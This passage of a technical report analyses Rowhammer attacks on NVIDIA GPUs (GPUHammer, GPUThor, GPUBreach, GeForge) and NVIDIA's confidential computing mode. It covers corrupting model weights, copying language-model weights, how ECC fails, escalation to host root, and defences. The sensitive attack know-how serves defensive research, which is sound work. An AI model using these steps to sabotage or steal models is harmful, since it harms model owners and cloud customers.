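This is sabotage, and an operator would soon notice it. Reloading the model from disk would repair the damage, but the attacker could repeat the attack. A hidden trojan like the one Costales and colleagues planted requires changes to particular weights, which GPUHammer did not attempt. Far fewer changes may be enough in some models. *PrisonBreak* (2025), which Lin and colleagues cite, jailbroke a language model with at most 25 targeted flips. The attacker would, however, need a weak memory cell at each targeted bit.

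Rowhammer might also reveal data. How readily a cell flips depends partly on the bits stored around it, so an attacker could try to infer a neighbour's bits by watching which of their own bits flip. Both papers raise this possibility without testing it.

### The sharing arrangement GPUHammer assumes

GPUHammer assumes that the attacker and the victim are different customers who take turns on one GPU through time-slicing. Both keep data in the same GPU memory banks between turns, and ECC is off. The attacker has no administrator rights.

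The attacker first looks for weak cells in their own memory, then releases the memory around one of them so that the victim's weights end up there. This worked because the victim used the RAPIDS Memory Manager, software common in machine learning that reuses released memory immediately. NVIDIA's standard function for reserving memory waits longer before reusing it, and Lin and colleagues left that case for later work.

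They also assumed turns of 250 milliseconds, the default in one scheduling program and long enough for about ten refresh periods. Kim and colleagues measured turns of at most about 2 milliseconds on consumer cards. With turns that short, a busy victim would interrupt the hammering many times between refreshes. The attacker could still wait until the victim was idle, because the weights stay in memory during that time.

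Lin and colleagues conclude that either MIG or NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, would prevent this attack between customers because their data would never share a memory bank. The researchers did not test this. NVIDIA doesn't offer MIG on the A6000 or on any of the other cards in which GPUThor flipped bits.

### What ECC costs and how it fails

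NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 with a notice recommending system-level ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC would have stopped GPUHammer because all eight flips were single-bit errors, which it can correct.

ECC on these cards uses about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. They say systems with such cards leave it off by default. The group later rented three cards for GPUThor from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on.

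The memory controller stores check bits with each block of data. When it reads the block, it can correct any single flipped bit and detect, but not correct, any two. The simplest code that can do this stores every bit four times. If the original bit is 0, the controller's response depends on how many copies have flipped:

| Flips | Bits in memory | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | Returns 0 |
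| 1 | 0001 | Changes the 1 back and returns 0 |
| 2 | 0011 | Reports an error, because there is no majority |
| 3 | 0111 | Changes the remaining 0 to 1 and returns 1 |

After three flips, the correct bit looks like the error. The controller "repairs" it, returns the wrong value and counts one successful correction.

Real codes need far fewer check bits but have the same weakness. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so three flips can leave the data one bit away from a valid pattern with the wrong contents.

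NVIDIA has not disclosed which error-correcting code it uses. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused on the A6000 that one check byte protects every 16 bytes of data. But an error-correcting code needs at least nine check bits to detect every double error in 16 bytes, one more than a byte holds. Either some double errors are treated as single ones, or the code works differently from what they infer.

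### How many more bits GPUThor flips

GPUThor opens the row beside the victim's data up to 110,000 times per refresh period. That is 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer and about nine times the number needed to flip the weakest cells. It can do this partly because target row refresh intervenes less often than earlier researchers had assumed.

Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on four GDDR6 workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. They tested four banks per card for 24 hours each, with ECC off.

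| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | Increase | GPUThor flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 790× | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 987× | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 143× | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 2,602× | 114,488 |

The per-gigabyte figures are extrapolated from four banks, which together hold only a quarter or half of a gigabyte. On the A5000, about one bit in 23,000 flipped. Blacksmith, a leading attack on DDR4 main memory, reached 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

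Reports of the increase over earlier attacks vary because they compare different cards. The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times is GPUThor's rate on the A5000 divided by GPUHammer's original rate on the A6000. Root (2026), in an article for the security company Kaspersky also titled *GPUThor*, gives a range of about 7,000 to 23,000 times. The lower figure compares GPUThor's result on the A6000 with GPUHammer's original eight flips. When both attacks ran on the same card in the same study, the increase was between 143 and 2,602 times.

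Across the four cards, Lin and colleagues counted 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These counts also come from the tests with ECC off, so they only indicate how often ECC would have failed. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports them as errors that occurred with ECC on.

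### GPUThor with ECC on

The researchers could turn on ECC only on the A6000, which they had in their own laboratory. Hammering four banks caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that ECC silently miscorrected by flipping a fourth bit. The earlier test of this card had found only 53 double flips within 16 bytes, so it underestimated the risk.

An uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. On the A6000, the attack caused about one such error an hour on average. The Next Web gives one reset every two hours, which doesn't match the paper. For the A5000, Lin and colleagues estimate one error every 20 minutes. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as another study found for cloud servers, an attacked A6000 would be unavailable for about five and a half hours a day.

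The card also replaces the affected row with a spare after each of these errors, but every bank has only eight spares. The ninth error in a bank marks the GPU as defective and eligible for replacement, and the attack reached that point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a new card under warranty.

A detected error usually interrupts a model rather than making it give wrong answers. But programs on the GPU can keep running for up to 10 milliseconds after the error, and the data they read may be more corrupted than before, because ECC's failed attempts at correction often flipped more bits, leaving about five wrong on average.

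A silent error would leave a wrong weight in use with no warning. GPUThor produced only one such error with ECC on, and an error like this would have to hit an important bit of a weight to ruin a model. ECC therefore still makes this kind of sabotage much harder, though the researchers did not repeat the attack on image classifiers with ECC on. The greater danger is that an attacker can use a few well-placed flips to take over the GPU's page tables, which the researchers did on the A6000 despite ECC.

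ECC can help an attacker find weak cells, because the card counts the errors it corrects and any user can read the counter. Administrators can watch the same counter for a sudden rise, but it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and counts miscorrections as ordinary corrections.

### Which other GPUs are vulnerable

No other GPU in either study had any flips. GPUThor's tests of these cards covered only 1 GB of memory on each.

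| GPU | Memory | GPUHammer | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips | Flips |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Not tested | Flips |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | GDDR6 | No flips | No flips |
| A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | Not tested | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | Not tested | No flips |
| A30 | HBM2 | Not tested | No flips |
| A100 | HBM2e | No flips | Not tested |
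| Cards with HBM3 or GDDR7, including Blackwell | HBM3, GDDR7 | Not tested | Not tested |

The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 belong to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards and also use GDDR6. Lin and colleagues' appendix contradicts their discussion section, which says that every such card they tested had flips. The memory chips may explain the difference. The A6000 had Samsung chips, but the researchers could not identify who made the chips on the three rented cards.

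The A100 and newer data-centre GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, which makes it harder for one customer to stop everyone else's work. But they still use ECC that corrects one flip and detects two. Lin and colleagues argue that three flips would defeat it, but do not demonstrate this. An attacker would need to cause three flips close together, and nobody has yet reported even one on an A100.

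HBM3 and GDDR7 add error correction inside the memory chip, which hides single flips from the rest of the GPU. Researchers have bypassed similar protection in DDR5 main memory. Some Blackwell GPUs can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures in a bank. Lin and colleagues expect this to slow, but not prevent, an attack that depends on uncorrectable errors. The Next Web reports that they found no flips on GDDR7, but their paper lists no tests of GDDR7 cards.

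### How NVIDIA's advice changed

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August. The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new notice to 21 August and reports that NVIDIA saw no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e.

OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computers for scientific research, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, which restricts the GPU's access to main memory. It also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how customers share GPUs. OSG warns that neither ECC nor a driver update is a complete defence on its own. The flaw has no CVE number.

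NVIDIA and the researchers disagree about how much this advice helps. According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to control of the host. Lin and colleagues report gaining root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on, but this required a silent miscorrection, and they found only one. They also succeeded with detected errors, which are far more common, but only when the IOMMU was off.

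The test results so far support NVIDIA's recommendation of data-centre products, since neither study caused a bit flip on one. The researchers still have doubts about these products because the products' ECC has limits.

Root is more sceptical, writing that the researchers did not show that an attacker could run arbitrary code. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, because an attacker with root privileges on the host can run any program there. Root is right that an attack on newer accelerators remains unproven.

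The researchers plan to release GPUThor's code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. That is the opening day of the conference where they will present the paper. The code would let cloud providers and other researchers test the cards missing from the table, but it would also make the attack easier to copy.

### Defences on existing cards and in new hardware

An operator with one of the four vulnerable cards can turn on ECC and the IOMMU and keep untrusted programs off the GPU. Keeping them off matters even on a machine with a single customer, because an unprivileged program can use GPUThor there too. Rechecking the weights while the model runs, as Spoczynski and Melara propose, would detect a flipped weight even if ECC had missed it.

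NVIDIA could also change its software to make the attack take more work. Large programs currently receive the same physical memory each time they start, so an attacker can reuse a map of the rows. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver could randomise which memory they receive, with some loss of speed. Delaying the reuse of released memory would make it harder for an attacker to place a victim's weights on a weak cell, but it would use more memory.

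Stronger protection requires new hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest codes such as Chipkill, which servers use to keep running when a whole memory chip fails. These codes can correct several flips at once but need more check bits, and ECC already reduces the GPU's speed by up to a tenth.

Other designs aim to prevent the flips. With **refresh management**, the memory controller counts how often programs open rows in each bank and gives the memory extra time to refresh rows at risk. The standards for DDR5 and HBM3 include it, and some GDDR6X chips already use it. However, it may leak information on shared GPUs, since *Not So Refreshing* (2025) describes a side channel that exploits the extra refreshes.

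**Per-row activation counting** gives every row its own counter. When a count gets too high, the memory refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits can flip. An attacker can overload target row refresh by opening many different rows, but that doesn't work here because every row is counted. The DDR5 standard includes this method. Lin and colleagues say that nobody has yet established how much such defences would slow GPUs or how much storage they would need.

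## GPUBreach: from a flipped bit to reading another program's weights

GPUHammer could only damage weights stored in weak memory cells. A bit flip in a page table can do far more harm, because page tables determine which memory each program can reach. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a single flip to let an ordinary program read and write all the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, including a language model's weights. They then used the GPU to gain root access to the host.

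The attacker is an unprivileged user who can run programs on a GPU with ECC turned off. The victim may be another program sharing the GPU through time-slicing or MPS, including one in a different container. The step to the host also works on a machine with a single customer, where the attacker might be malware in an ordinary user's account.

### How a page table keeps programs apart

A GPU program refers to memory by virtual addresses. Each time it reads or writes, the GPU looks up the physical address in that program's page table, which has an entry for every page (a block of 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB). A program can't read another program's weights because none of the entries in its page table point to them. Only the GPU driver, which runs on the CPU with kernel privileges, is supposed to write the entries, and it never gives a program an entry that points to a page table.

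The page tables are in GPU memory, so on an A6000 Rowhammer can flip their bits too. Most of each page table entry is a physical address. Flipping one bit of that address changes it by a power of two, so the entry points to a different page. The GPU follows the altered entry as it would any other.

By itself, this gives the attacker one wrong page, which may be empty. The attacker gets much more if that page contains part of their own page table. The table below shows why, using invented page numbers and the attacker's two virtual addresses, A and B.

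| Stage | A leads to | B leads to | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | Page 4 (0100 in binary), the attacker's data | Page 6, the attacker's data | Only the attacker's data |
| After the flip | Page 12 (1100), which holds the entry for B | Page 6 | The entry for B, by writing to A |
| After the attacker changes that entry | Page 12 | Page 9, the victim's weights | Any page, by changing the entry again |

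The attacker needs only one successful flip. Everything afterwards consists of ordinary reads and writes, which the page table now permits.

The attacker can flip a bit in a page table only if the table is next to the attacker's data on the memory chip. The driver normally keeps the two apart. But when the region it reserves for page tables is full, the driver takes more space from the pool it uses for programs' data, and an attacker can exploit this.

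Lin and colleagues searched six of the card's memory banks for weak cells, which took about 21 hours. They found 34 flips, nine of which could redirect a page table entry in a way useful to an attacker. Once the attacker knew a suitable cell, the attack took 17 seconds on average. The step that flips the entry worked in 22 of 50 attempts.

### Reading a language model's weights

The researchers report in an appendix that they used this access to copy the weights of language models from a server program running on the same GPU. They tested public models with 7 or 8 billion weights from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma). Each model takes up about 16 GB, and copying all of it took about a minute and a half.

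This is far faster than any of the side channels. If the copy covered only the model's 16 GB, it ran at about 180 MB per second. At that speed, copying the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B would take 13 minutes. But a model of that size would be spread over at least three A6000s, and the attacker would have to reach the memory of each one. The attacker would also need a way to send the copy out of the data centre.

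The researchers used the copied weights only to identify the model's family. For each layer, they calculated the average weight, the spread of the weights and the proportion of zeros, and compared these figures with those of four reference models. This took about 15 minutes. They tested seven other versions of the models, such as chat models trained further from the originals, and all seven matched the right family with a similarity of at least 0.97 out of 1. The researchers could not distinguish a base model from its chat version this way, because their scores were almost identical.

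Lin and colleagues did not report how many of the copied weights were correct or try to run a model from the copy, leaving that to later work. An attacker would first have to put the pages in the right order, as Jain and colleagues did when they rebuilt models from raw GPU memory. GPUBreach should make this easier, because an attacker who can read all GPU memory can also read the victim's page table, which records the order. Nobody has tested this yet, but there is little reason to doubt that a full copy is possible, because the attacker reads the stored numbers directly rather than inferring them from a noisy signal.

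### Catching data that lasts less than a millisecond

The researchers tested whether the attack could also catch short-lived data by trying to steal private keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The victim repeatedly used cuPQC to agree on a key with another party. Each private key stayed in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, while reading all of the card's memory takes more than ten seconds.

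The attacker therefore had to predict where the key would appear. The library tended to use the same memory locations each time, which narrowed the search to about 100 pages. Reading 2 MB took 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds, so the attacker could read a likely page before the key disappeared. In 1,000 key exchanges, the attacker recovered 44 complete private keys (4.4%). That is enough to compromise a service that makes many exchanges, since each stolen key may expose a separate connection.

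The researchers did not try to read a KV cache, but it should be an easier target than these keys because it stays in memory at least until the model finishes its answer. At 180 MB per second, copying the cache for a thousand-token conversation with Llama 3 70B would take about two seconds.

### One altered branch in cuBLAS

An attacker who can write to GPU memory can change the code that uses the weights as well as the weights themselves. Many machine learning programs multiply matrices with cuBLAS, a closed-source NVIDIA library whose GPU code sits in GPU memory while a model runs. Lin and colleagues looked for a single branch in this code that, if changed, would ruin every model using it. A branch is an instruction that makes a program jump to another part of its code, often only if a condition holds.

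The code contained 5,436 candidate branches. The researchers first disabled branches at random for 24 hours but found nothing suitable. They then disabled large blocks of code and kept only the blocks that affected accuracy, which left 25 branches. They tried disabling each one and chose the branch that did the most damage with little effect on speed. This second search took less than two hours and used only AlexNet, but the same change also ruined the other four image networks.

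| Network | Change in latency (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −6.6 | 80.3 | 0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | −2.9 | 77.2 | 0.1 |
| VGG16 | −4.3 | 72.2 | 0.1 |
| InceptionV3 | −6.6 | 69.9 | 0.1 |
| AlexNet | +1.3 | 56.7 | 0.1 |

GPUHammer did about as much damage to the same five networks by flipping one bit of a weight. An operator, who knows what the weights should be, could detect that flip by hashing them again while the model runs, as Spoczynski and Melara propose. That check would miss GPUBreach's change to the library, which leaves the weights intact. Hashing the library's file on disk would miss it too, because the attacker changes only the copy in GPU memory, which users normally can't inspect.

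The researchers call the attack stealthy because the model doesn't crash, still outputs valid categories and runs at nearly its usual speed. But its answers are no better than guesses. An operator who regularly sent the model a few images with known answers would notice the problem almost at once. Restarting the program should repair the damage by loading a clean copy of the library.

A less conspicuous attack would use a trojan like the one Costales and colleagues planted, which leaves most answers intact. GPUBreach provides the access this requires, since it lets an attacker without root on the host write any value anywhere in GPU memory. Lin and colleagues did not test such a trojan, nor did they test the cuBLAS change on language models.

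### Why the IOMMU did not protect the host

A GPU can use direct memory access to read and write main memory without the CPU copying the data. Every entry in the GPU's page table has a field that shows whether the address is in GPU memory or main memory. An attacker who controls the page table can change this field to make the GPU read or write main memory.

The IOMMU is meant to prevent this by limiting the device to the parts of main memory that the operating system has opened to it. A hijacked GPU can reach all of main memory, including the operating system's kernel, if the IOMMU is off, but only a few regions that the driver needs if it is on.

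GPUBreach got past the IOMMU through one of these permitted regions. The GPU contains a small management processor that reports to the driver by writing messages into a queue in main memory, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write there. The IOMMU checks only the address of each write, so it can't distinguish a genuine message from one the attacker's program put in the queue.

The driver treated every message as genuine. Each message includes its own length, and the driver copied the message into a fixed-size buffer in kernel memory. It checked that the whole message had arrived, but not that it would fit. An overlong message therefore overwrote the data next to the buffer, including addresses that the driver used later. By choosing what to write there, the attacker could make the driver write four bytes anywhere in kernel memory, which was enough to change the user identity of the attacker's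 own program to root.

With root on the host, the attacker can do anything that malware with administrator rights can do, including copying models from the server's other GPUs. But Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn certain kernel addresses through other known side channels. The forged messages also leave the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which an attentive administrator might notice.

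The researchers read the driver's code and found the same kind of mistake in dozens of places. In some of them, the developers had written a check, but it ran only in test versions of the driver. The step to the host worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 data-centre card, though the researchers simulated the bit flip on these cards because they had not observed any real ones. The driver flaw therefore doesn't depend on the type of GPU memory, and an attacker who gained control of a GPU's page tables in some other way could use it too.

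### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other groups worked on page-table attacks at the same time. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, found flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, but on none of eight cards from the newer RTX 6000 Ada generation. GPUBreach's reviewers noted that the paper had shown real flips and a complete attack on only one GPU, an A6000. The *GDDRHammer* results suggest that this card was not unusual, though the cards varied greatly, from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte.

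About 9% of the bit flips that Hu and colleagues found could be used to attack page tables. Over 100 trials, their program took an average of 63.2 seconds to flip a bit and reach any part of main memory.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the page directory, a higher-level table that tells the GPU where to find the page tables. A flip there made the GPU use a fake page table that the attacker had written as ordinary data. They found 1,171 flips on their main target, the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports another 202 on an RTX A6000.

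| Attack | Cards with flips | Target | IOMMU during the step to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Page table | On |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Page table | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Page directory | Off |

The GDDRHammer paper doesn't list the IOMMU among its assumptions, but in GPUThor Lin and colleagues note that both GDDRHammer and GeForge had it disabled. That is realistic for many machines. Schneier on Security says it is off in default BIOS settings, and Lin and colleagues say it is often off by default on Ubuntu. Turning it on stops GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching all of main memory, but it doesn't protect weights in GPU memory.

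Owners of desktop cards have fewer options than owners of an A6000. The Hacker News quotes the GPUBreach researchers as saying they know of no mitigation for desktop and laptop GPUs without ECC.

### Where the attack applies

The GPUBreach attack depends on unified virtual memory (UVM), which lets the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses and moves pages between them as needed. The paper includes a table of the settings in which the attack works, but the two entries for UVM are swapped and contradict the paper's text. This report corrects them.

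| Feature | Does the attack work with it off? | Does it work with it on? |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Yes | No |
| UVM | No | Yes |
| IOMMU | Yes | Yes |
| MPS | Yes | Yes |
| MIG | Yes | Unknown |
| NVIDIA's confidential computing mode | Yes | Unknown |

UVM is available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation, including under MPS, MIG and confidential computing. NVIDIA disables it in some setups where virtual machines share a GPU, such as when they take turns using it, so the attack in its present form doesn't work there.

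**MPS** doesn't help because the programs' data and page tables are still in the same physical memory. Their separate address spaces depend on the page tables that the attacker corrupts.

GPUBreach did not test **MIG**, so whether it would stop the attack is unknown. If someone produced a flip on a card that offers MIG, the result would depend on whether the hardware checks an instance's boundaries after looking up the physical address. If it does, a corrupted page table would give the attacker access only to their own instance's memory.

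**Confidential computing** has also not been tested against GPUBreach. It leaves GPU memory unencrypted, so an attacker who controlled the page tables could still read the weights. The attacker would first have to get a program inside the virtual machine that has exclusive use of the GPU.

The "No" for **ECC** is out of date for the A6000. GPUBreach used only single-bit flips, which ECC corrects, but GPUThor later took over the page tables of an A6000 with ECC on. Lin and colleagues found that 26 of GPUThor's 94 detected errors could redirect a page table entry, as could its one silent error. With the IOMMU off, gaining root access after a detected error took less than a millisecond, so the attacker had root before the GPU stopped their program.

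Finding suitable errors without triggering ECC alerts took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. ECC is therefore a serious obstacle but no longer a complete defence. With ECC off, the stronger hammering cut the time needed to find a weak cell and take over the page tables on the A6000 from about 22 hours to about one minute. The attack was just as quick on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. Nobody has tested whether ECC would protect the page tables on those three cards.

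### Repairing the page tables and the driver

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. The researchers propose changes to the driver and the hardware.

The driver could **keep page tables permanently apart from programs' data**, even when the first region is full. The attacker could then no longer hammer the rows beside a page table by reading their own data. They might still try to disturb neighbouring rows indirectly, by making the GPU look up page table entries repeatedly. Researchers have done this on CPUs, but Lin and colleagues expect it to be harder on GPUs, whose memory takes longer to respond.

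The separation between page tables and data would have to follow the physical layout of the chip. Hu and colleagues found that rows with neighbouring addresses are often not physical neighbours, and that a row could disturb another up to 15 rows away by address. A small gap in addresses might therefore leave some page tables and data next to each other on the chip.

Placing page tables at random locations would make the attack less reliable. The driver could also stop using small pages, which the attack needs to fill the page table region without running out of memory. However, programs that share data between the CPU and GPU could then wait up to 256 times as long for a page.

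In a hardware fix, the GPU would store a **message authentication code** with each page table entry, as *SILK* does with blocks of data, and check it before using the address. Unlike ECC, this would still work with three or more flips. Lin and colleagues say it would stop their exploit completely. An attacker could still flip bits in the weights unless the GPU protected those too, and flips in page tables might still crash programs.

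Finally, **the driver could treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted**. It would copy each message to memory the GPU can't access, then check the lengths and other values in that copy before using them. Copying first prevents a hijacked GPU from changing a message after the driver has checked it. This needs no new hardware, but NVIDIA would have to fix the driver's code in dozens of places. It would stop GPUBreach from taking over a host with the IOMMU on, but by then the attacker could already have copied the weights from the GPU.

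## NVIDIA's confidential computing mode and what it leaves exposed

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its data in main memory, but a model runs mostly on the GPU, and its weights have to cross the PCIe link to get there. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2021) shows how to reconstruct neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic and reports that the copies were as accurate as the originals.

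Encrypting main memory doesn't protect the data a virtual machine sends to an ordinary GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine has to place the data in memory that the host can also read. Software can encrypt data before sending it to a disk or network card, because these devices only store it or pass it on, but a GPU has to compute with the data and so needs a way to decrypt it.

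NVIDIA built this ability into its H100 data-centre GPU as a confidential computing mode. The mode works only with a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, such as those with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The kernel driver is the only open part of the design. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how the mode works in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, using the driver's source code and NVIDIA's talks and patents. They also added code to the driver to record what it did, and labelled as speculation whatever they could not observe. The group, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented a later version of the paper at the MLSys conference in 2026.

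### Graviton and other earlier designs

Researchers had proposed confidential GPUs before NVIDIA sold one. In *Graviton* (2018), Volos, Vaswani and Bruno suggested changing the GPU's command processor, which accepts work from the driver. Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, so Volos's team could test the design only in emulation. Another design, HIX, changed the hardware that connects the GPU to the CPU, but it did not protect PCIe traffic or GPU memory from an attacker with physical access.

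Other groups tried to secure GPUs without new hardware. *Honeycomb*, for example, analyses each GPU program when it loads and rejects unsafe ones. NVIDIA had an advantage over all of them because it could change both the chip and the firmware.

### Verified start-up

NVIDIA assumes that the attacker controls the host and can therefore try to install new firmware on the GPU. Malicious firmware could simply hand over the weights. To prevent this, the GPU runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. Three small processors inside it start in order:

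1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Code built into the chip checks its firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
2. This processor verifies and starts the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. GPUBreach forged this processor's messages to the driver.
3. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, which decrypts data and checks signed commands. NVIDIA has not disclosed how it verifies SEC2's firmware, but Gu and colleagues assume that it checks a signature here too.

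A valid signature proves only that NVIDIA wrote the firmware. Old versions with known flaws have valid signatures too, so the customer also needs to know which version is running. According to NVIDIA, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first whose GPUs measure their firmware at start-up and can report the result.

### Key agreement

The driver inside the confidential virtual machine then uses the Diffie–Hellman method to agree on a secret with the GPU System Processor. Each side combines its own secret number with a value it receives from the other. Both arrive at the same result, but someone who only watches the exchange cannot calculate it.

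On an H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from this shared secret. Six protect communication with the GPU System Processor and another six with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has separate keys for the two directions, with one set for the operating system's drivers and another for ordinary programs.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how these keys protect a message. The sender encrypts it with AES-GCM, a standard method that also adds an authentication tag, so the receiver can reject altered messages. The encryption also depends on a counter that both sides advance after every message, so identical data looks different each time. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the receiver rejects it because the counter has advanced.

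The counter eventually runs out, and heavy use of one key gives an attacker more data to analyze, so the software should replace keys periodically. NVIDIA said in its 2023 white paper on the H100 that keys were replaced automatically. But in its February release notes, NVIDIA (2024) listed key replacement as a missing feature and told customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur again describe key replacement as automatic.

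### The firewall around GPU memory

On an ordinary server, the host reaches a GPU through windows in the PCIe address space. One window maps to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, and another maps to its memory. An administrator can read and change both.

In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU hides most of the registers and closes off a protected region of memory, which can make up about 90% of the total. Once a compute unit has used the protected region, the GPU also blocks it from accessing memory outside that region. A copy engine can move data out, but it encrypts the data first.

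NVIDIA says that in confidential computing mode, the H100 also reports only basic information about the card's health to the small management computer that technicians use to inspect a server remotely. The mode disables the GPU's electrical debugging port and performance counters. Researchers once used such counters to infer the size of a neural network.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on two H100s, one with the mode on and one with it off. From the host, they read the entire 16 MB register window as about 4.2 million four-byte fields. The share of fields that returned a non-zero value was 7.94% with the mode off and 0.02% (1,042 fields) with it on. Almost all the others returned zero, so an attacker can't tell a hidden register from an unused one.

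The drop is large, but these percentages do not measure how much secret information remains exposed, because a field that holds the card's temperature counts as much as one that describes a customer's work. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why the 1,042 fields have to stay visible. The scan tested only whether the host could read the registers, not whether it could change them.

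### The route of a weight matrix

Suppose that the serving software has decrypted a model file inside the virtual machine and wants to load one layer's weight matrix.

1. The matrix starts in the virtual machine's private memory. The serving software can read it, but the host finds only ciphertext there.
2. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the matrix with a copy engine's key and writes the result to a staging buffer in shared main memory. NVIDIA also calls this a bounce buffer.
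3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. It checks the tag, decrypts the matrix and writes the plaintext to the protected region of GPU memory.
5. The compute units read the weights from there as they would on any other GPU.

Results return the same way. The host can read the staging buffer, and a physical attacker can record the PCIe traffic, as in the Hermes attack, but neither has the key to decrypt the data.

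Both can still see how much data passes and when. The volume at start-up would reveal roughly how large the model is, because encryption hardly changes the length of the data. The extra work also slows requests by 21% to 30% for the two models tested in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

### Attestation from a key in the chip

None of this protects a model owner if the GPU is fake or its operator has switched confidential computing mode off. The owner therefore needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and the mode is on before sending it anything secret.

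NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the source of this evidence, a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. The GPU produces a report of its identity, firmware measurements and security settings, and signs it with a key derived from this built-in identity. NVIDIA's patents and one of its talks differ on which security processor produces the report. Gu and colleagues say the difference does not affect security, since the customer has to trust both processors anyway.

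A verifier checks that the key's certificate is genuine and that NVIDIA has not revoked it, then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. NVIDIA runs a remote service that does this for the GPU and the confidential virtual machine together.

According to NVIDIA, the driver refuses all work until attestation software, or a user, marks the GPU as ready. A careless operator could therefore mark it as ready without checking the attestation report. The mode also has a developer variant, which re-enables the performance counters and marks the GPU as ready automatically. The GPU's report identifies this variant, and attestation then fails. Model owners can protect themselves in both cases by withholding the model's decryption key until a verifier has approved the report.

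The attestation check usually happens once, at start-up, although NVIDIA recommends repeating it regularly. The model owner also depends on NVIDIA at almost every step, because the company makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and often runs the verifier.

### Six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU

Besides weights, PCIe carries the driver's commands to the GPU, error reports sent back to the driver, and requests to erase GPU memory. NVIDIA had to protect each of these separately because it had written much of the software assuming a trusted host. Gu and colleagues examined six paths for anything the host could still see or change.

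| Path | What it carries | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls | Commands to the GPU System Processor, and its replies | Message headers and positions in the queues |
| Memory transfers by the same processor | Small blocks of GPU memory | Duration, which reveals large transfers |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each report |
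| Unified virtual memory | Pages and changes to page tables | Queue pointers and semaphores of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase memory | The commands, and the semaphores that report completion |
| CUDA | Weights, inputs and GPU code | Unknown |

The experiments recovered metadata, such as when the driver sent a command and how long the GPU took to respond, but no weights, prompts or answers.

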